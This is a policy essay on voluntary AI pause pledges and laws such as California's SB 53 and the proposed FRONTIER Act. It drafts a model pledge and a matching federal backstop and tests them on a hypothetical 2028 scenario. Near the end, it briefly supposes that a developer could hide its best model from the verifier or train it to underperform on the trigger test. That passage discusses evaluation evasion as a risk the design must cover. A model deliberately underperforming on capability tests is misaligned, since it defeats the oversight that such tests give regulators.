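China comes up in almost every argument against a pause, so its real influence is hard to judge. Johnson and Cruz both cited it, and Amodei accepts that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead allows. But China regulates its own developers. According to Zhang and colleagues, since August 2023 it has required providers of public-facing generative AI to register models that could influence public opinion and pass a security assessment before release. Those rules mostly concern content and don't limit training, but they make it harder to argue that any regulation at all would give China the lead.

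The pledges seem to have played a smaller part so far, mainly by giving leaders who already opposed regulation something to cite. This is tentative, because the news would not have reported an undecided legislator quietly losing interest in a bill after the accord.

The next Congress should make it easier to tell the explanations apart, because each one predicts a different fate for a bill with a pause clause:

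| Main obstacle | What would probably happen to the clause in 2027 |
|---|---|
| Pledges | Undecided members cite the accord as a reason to wait, and change their minds if a company breaks it |
| White House opposition | Both chambers pass it and the president vetoes it |
| China | It gains votes if Congress makes it conditional on Chinese limits, or if China accepts some |
| Lobbying | It disappears from the text in committee after companies object |

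Several of these explanations could be true together, and a party that expects a veto may not seek a vote. Successive drafts of a bill would help show which ones apply, particularly alongside lobbying records that show who met whom between drafts. Researchers could also count how often legislators mentioned the companies' promises before and after 29 September, with a separate count for legislators who had not taken a position.

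To test the effect of pledges more directly, researchers could score the companies on the accord's four layers, as Wang and colleagues did for the 2023 commitments, and send the scores to a random half of congressional offices. If the accord is reducing support for a law, low scores should raise support in the offices that receive them. If the obstacle is instead White House opposition or China, the scores should make little difference.

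## How laws change pledges, and how to write the two together

Once a state requires developers to follow their own safety frameworks, it becomes riskier for them to break a pledge and also riskier to make a precise one.

### Laws that enforce a company's own promises

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework. According to the enacted text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the framework must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, including how it defines dangerous capabilities and how it reviews its safeguards before deploying a model or using it extensively in-house. The law sets no danger threshold and doesn't require developers to say they would ever stop. A company could apparently comply by writing that its chief executive will look at the test results and decide whether to proceed.

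If a developer promises to pause and then breaks the promise, only the state's Attorney General can sue for the fine of up to $1 million. The law doesn't provide for a court order to make the developer stop.

The developer can also drop the promise without anyone's approval, but it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. When Anthropic announced its compliance framework, it wrote, accurately, that SB 53 ensures such commitments "can't be abandoned quietly later". Less than two months after the law took effect, Anthropic abandoned its pause commitment and published its reasons at length, which is about all that SB 53 would have required.

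Anthropic wrote a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and said that its scaling policy would remain voluntary. The Attorney General might argue that the scaling policy also meets the law's broad definition of a framework, but Anthropic could reply that it has already named the compliance framework as the document it must follow. Any developer can separate the two documents in this way, using cautious wording in the one the state can enforce and more ambitious wording in the other.

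SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. This ban might cover a pledge in an essay if the company never meant to keep it. But the law exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, and it would be hard to prove that a company did not "expect" to pause.

Checking compliance is another problem. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that enforcement depends on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The advocacy group quotes Governor Newsom as saying the bill "does a little, not enough". Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) rates the law "vague" on safety, accountability and governance, partly because it does not require independent audits.

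Illinois does require audits, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. But if a company's framework is vague, an auditor will probably find that the company complied with it. New York's requirement that developers "describe in detail" how they test for dangerous capabilities, which Zhang and colleagues quote, may help a little more.

The FRONTIER Act goes further. It would give the Commerce Department 180 days to set minimum requirements for frameworks and would require large developers to undergo an annual audit, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). The penalty would be up to $1 million per violation per day, so a single violation lasting 90 days could cost up to $90 million. An earlier draft also provided for injunctions, according to the same office's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). For a pause, an injunction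 matters more than a fine because a court could order the company to stop.

However, the bill also has a vague standard. Assessors at the largest developers would judge whether a model's safeguards are good enough that its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A company that expects its model to cure major diseases could use this standard to justify a great deal of risk.

### Whether developers have weakened their promises in response

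A law that enforces frameworks gives developers a reason to make vague promises, because those are hard to break. The fine for breaking a promise is only a small part of that reason, and company lawyers may worry more about victims or investors quoting the broken promise in a lawsuit.

There is little evidence that this has happened. The timing of Anthropic's rewrite fits, but Williams and Freund do not report SB 53 among the company's reasons, and Anthropic had already widened its exception for careless rivals almost a year before California passed the law. Stelling and colleagues found weak halt clauses across the industry in December 2025, after the law had passed but before it took effect. Companies might have weakened their promises in anticipation, and a company that did so to avoid penalties would be unlikely to admit it.

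To test whether legal exposure makes companies vague, researchers could compare each company's legally binding documents with its voluntary ones. If it does, "will" would change to "may" mainly in the binding documents. It is also hard to tell whether the laws have made companies keep their promises. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), outside assessments of compliance are still limited, partly because no standardised audits exist.

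### When the minimum becomes the maximum

When a law sets a minimum, companies may do no more than it requires. Managers who have just paid for compliance may see no reason to spend more, and a company that does only what the law requires can still call itself responsible.

Anthropic's behaviour offers some evidence on both sides. The company introduced public risk reports when it dropped the pause commitment, but Williams and Freund observe that their contents look broadly consistent with what SB 53 already requires developers to report every quarter. The state keeps the quarterly reports confidential, so publishing similar information is still an addition. The embedded evaluators and the 14-day wait go beyond what any of the three state laws requires. A company that published a framework only because the law required it would be a better test.

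Legislators can also keep raising the minimum. Amodei wrote in June 2026 that Anthropic had supported transparency laws partly so that legislators could later use the evidence to write more precise rules. Federal preemption can prevent states from doing that.

### The case for one national standard

Businesses object mainly to the cost of following many different laws. Washington Legal Foundation (2025) argues that these costs are largely fixed, so they burden startups most, and that they multiply when a company operates in several states. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) calls a patchwork of rules "costly, confusing, and self-defeating".

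The technology trade group CCIA estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that about $561 billion of this would be extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and that the figure depends on the group's own assumptions. CCIA also counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025.

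These arguments are weak when applied to frontier safety. SB 53 requires a safety framework only from developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so it affects few startups. If several states impose similar requirements, a developer that meets the strictest one has mostly met the others.

A better argument for a national rule on pausing is that a state would struggle to stop a training run in another state's data centre. If each state had its own trigger, developers also could not be sure that their rivals had to stop at the same time. Within California, SB 53 similarly overrides any city or county rule adopted since the start of 2025 on frontier developers' catastrophic risks, so San Francisco probably cannot impose the pause that protesters requested in September.

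The main argument against preemption is that states have passed frontier safety laws and Congress has not. According to Just Security, the White House's proposal mainly targets state laws that impose reporting requirements on frontier developers or could make them liable for catastrophic harm. If Congress overrode those laws and put little in their place, voluntary pledges would be almost the only restraint left.

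Congress has been moving away from fully preempting state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on such laws from a budget bill. By June 2026 a bipartisan draft proposed preempting them for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The FRONTIER Act followed in July, and the Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte (2026) presented it as a uniform national standard that would prevent a patchwork of state laws. On 19 November his co-sponsor, Lori Trahan, announced a revision that would let more protective state laws stand. Broadband Breakfast reports that the full text was not yet public at the end of the month.

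Amodei also wants federal minimum standards that states can exceed in most areas. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees on frontier safety but would accept federal law overriding state law on matters such as deepfakes and child safety. For pauses, the best compromise is probably a single federal trigger and stop order, with states free to add stricter duties.

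### Compliance as a defence in court

A developer that has harmed someone may argue in court that it followed the rules. If Congress has overridden state liability law, that argument can end the case. In 1992, the Supreme Court held that a federal law on cigarette warnings blocked some claims that tobacco companies had failed to warn smokers. Even where Congress has not overridden state law, a company can present compliance as evidence that it took reasonable care. A pause law would make this defence especially strong, because developers could say that the regulator had let them resume.

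Amodei opposes such a shield. He writes, in the passage Mowshowitz quotes, that AI companies should be responsible for harms they cause by failing to take reasonable care, and that "simply complying with AI legislation" should not protect them. He also thinks liability alone is not enough. This seems right, since a company can't compensate anyone after a large enough catastrophe.

SB 53 leaves all of developers' duties under other laws in place. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would preserve generally applicable state laws. These should include ordinary negligence law, though courts would have to settle the details.

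Liability can also discourage pledges, because a plaintiff could use a broken promise as evidence of carelessness. Legislators can reduce this problem by requiring every frontier developer to adopt a specific stopping rule, so that a company with a precise pledge is not much more exposed to lawsuits than a company without a pledge.

### Rivals outside the country

A US law can stop every American rival without meeting Anthropic's June condition, because the company wants labs in several countries to stop. The developers would then pause only because the law required it, and the pledge would not keep them from resuming when the law expired.

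The law could even make the condition harder to meet, because while American developers were paused, more foreign ones would come near the frontier and count as rivals. The Institute for Law & AI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* warns that if only the United States paused, Chinese models would eventually overtake American ones, though that could take longer than a short pause would last. A pledge can allow for foreign developers catching up by setting separate conditions for domestic and foreign rivals.

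### Choices in writing a pledge

The trigger should be a result an outsider can measure. A Carnegie Endowment primer on "if-then commitments", another name for risk-triggered pledges, suggests leaving a buffer so that the trigger is met when a dangerous ability is close but not yet present. Testers need to try hard to get the model's best performance, and to keep the tasks secret so that the model can't have memorised the answers.

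The pledge should name the rivals whose participation matters, because companies could dispute who is "at or near the frontier" just when they need to decide whether to pause. It should also be a threshold pledge, which takes effect once enough companies join, so that no single company has a veto.

The verifier can leave most trade secrets out of its reports, but no company should be able to delay or redact its finding on whether each developer has stopped. The rule for resuming should be fixed in advance too, with a time limit in case nobody can agree that the danger has passed.

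Companies tend to rewrite open-ended promises that become inconvenient, so a promise that expires after two years but can't be withdrawn before then is worth more than a permanent one the company can edit.

Finally, signatories should promise to support legislation and publish any bill text they give legislators. Anthropic's leaked draft shows why public essays are not enough. A government could not safely enforce this part of the pledge, because making a company support a law would raise serious free-speech problems.

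### Choices in writing a law

A backstop is a legal pause that takes effect if no verified voluntary pause exists by a set date. The date needs to come soon after the trigger, because companies that have paused will not wait long for a competitor that hasn't. Legislators also have to set minimum standards for pledges, or a weak pledge could satisfy the law.

The clause on foreign developers is the hardest to write. A domestic pause that continues whatever happens abroad could let foreign developers take the lead, but a pause that ends as soon as a foreign company refuses to join would rarely last. One compromise is to end the pause if a foreign rival demonstrates the dangerous ability that triggered it.

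The law should also include an antitrust exemption, which to guard against collusion should apply only while someone independent supervises the agreement.

### A model pledge and a matching backstop

The names and numbers here are placeholders, but the two texts have to use the same trigger and calendar.

Model pledge:

1. The verifier tests each signatory's best model, released or not, on 100 secret AI research projects that would each take an experienced researcher about a month. If a model completes 50, the verifier notifies all named developers that day.
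2. The named developers are A, B, C, D, E and F. If at least five have signed, all signatories stop within seven days of the notice.
3. Stopping means ending every training run that will exceed 10²⁶ operations, and not using a model that met the trigger to make other models more capable. Signatories may keep selling existing models and do safety research that the verifier approves.
4. The verifier publishes who has stopped within 14 days of the notice. No signatory may delay or redact this finding.
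5. Signatories resume when the verifier finds that their safeguards meet the standard attached to this pledge, or 120 days after the notice. If a named developer is still training after 60 days, the others may resume then.
6. This pledge expires on 31 December 2029. Until then no signatory may withdraw from it or weaken it.
7. Signatories publicly support a law at least as strict as this pledge, publish any bill text they give to legislators, and never cite the pledge as a reason to delay a law.

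Matching backstop:

1. Every developer that trains models above 10²⁶ operations must let a licensed verifier run the pledge's test, whether or not the developer has signed.
2. The government can enforce a signed pledge, except for its clause on legislation. Pledges and state laws may be stricter than this law.
3. If a developer is training above the limit between 30 and 120 days after the notice, the Secretary of Commerce must order it to stop within 48 hours. The order lasts until day 120, plus one day for each day the developer kept training after the signatories had stopped. The Secretary lifts it early if the developer meets the pledge's safety standard, and can renew it for 90 days on a fresh finding of danger.
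4. A developer can demand a hearing within 14 days but must stop in the meantime. Nobody may use or sell a model trained in breach of an order.
5. During the pause, no US company may supply chips or computing to a foreign developer that is still training above the limit. If such a developer releases a model that meets the trigger, everyone may resume.
6. Antitrust law does not apply to agreements that carry out the pledge, provided that the developers publish them, the verifier supervises them, and they don't cover prices, wages or customers. This protection ends with the pause.
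7. Complying with this law or with a pledge is not a defence to a claim for damages.

### One refusal among six developers

Suppose Congress passes the backstop in 2027, and that all six developers are American. A to E sign the pledge and F does not.

On 1 March 2028 the verifier finds that B's newest model has completed 53 of the 100 projects. The verifier notifies everyone that day. A to E stop on 8 March. F says the test is meaningless and does not stop. The verifier publishes its finding on 15 March. On 31 March, 30 days after the notice, the Secretary orders F to stop, and F stops on 2 April.

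F has trained for 25 days longer than its rivals. A to E resume on 29 June at the latest and F on 24 July, so each developer stops for 113 days. Without the extra 25 days in F's order, F would have gained training time over its rivals by refusing to sign. F would probably complain that Congress was punishing it for declining to make a voluntary promise, and a court might agree.

| | Pledge that needs all six | Model pledge alone | Backstop alone | Both |
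|---|---|---|---|---|
| A to E stop | Never | 8 March | 2 April | 8 March |
| F stops | Never | Never | 2 April | 2 April |
| A to E resume | Never stopped | 30 April | 29 June | 29 June |
| F resumes | Never stopped | Never stopped | 29 June | 24 July |
| If a court blocks the orders at once | No change | No change | Nobody stops | A to E stop until 30 April |

The model pledge by itself gives F 53 days to pull ahead, and a company that foresaw this might not sign. The backstop by itself is fairer, because all six stop on the same day, and it achieves most of what the combination does. The pledge adds 25 days in which five of the six have already stopped, when people know least about the danger. It also gives some protection if a court or an official blocks the law.

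A legislator who had to choose between the pledge and a government-mandated backstop should choose the backstop. It doesn't need the companies' consent, and the pledge shares most of its weaknesses.

### How the combination could still fail

The Secretary might not issue the order. The word "must" in the law gives someone grounds to sue, but a lawsuit could easily last beyond 30 April, when A to E may resume if F is still training. Congress could let state attorneys general sue for the order and give courts a short deadline. These measures would help against delay, but not against a president determined to keep F training.

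The trigger might also fail. B could hide its best model from the verifier, or train it to do badly on research projects. F could keep each run just under 10²⁶ operations, or spend March finding better training methods that no inspector would notice. The ban on using a model trained in breach would remove much of the reward for cheating, but F's researchers would still remember what they had learned.

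If F were Chinese, the United States could not order it to stop. The limits on chips and computing would have little effect at first because F would already have its own supply. A to E would stay paused until 29 June unless F released a model that met the trigger, so F could gain up to 113 days by keeping its best model secret. Whether that is acceptable depends on the size of the American lead in March 2028. A cautious legislator might shorten the pause when the lead is small, though developers are also most tempted to neglect safety when the race is close.

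The safeguards could also still fall short when the pause ends on 29 June. The Secretary would then have to either renew the pause, against the wishes of six powerful companies, or let them resume with a model that the verifier considers dangerous.

The backstop could itself prevent a stricter law if legislators decided that they had now dealt with AI. The break-even test for pledges also applies to the backstop, with a stricter law as the alternative.

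If Congress never passes the backstop, the developers could still sign the pledge, but they would have no antitrust exemption and no way to stop F. They could reduce the legal risk by submitting the text to the Department of Justice before signing, and they could reduce what they would lose to F by cutting the 60-day limit to 30 days.
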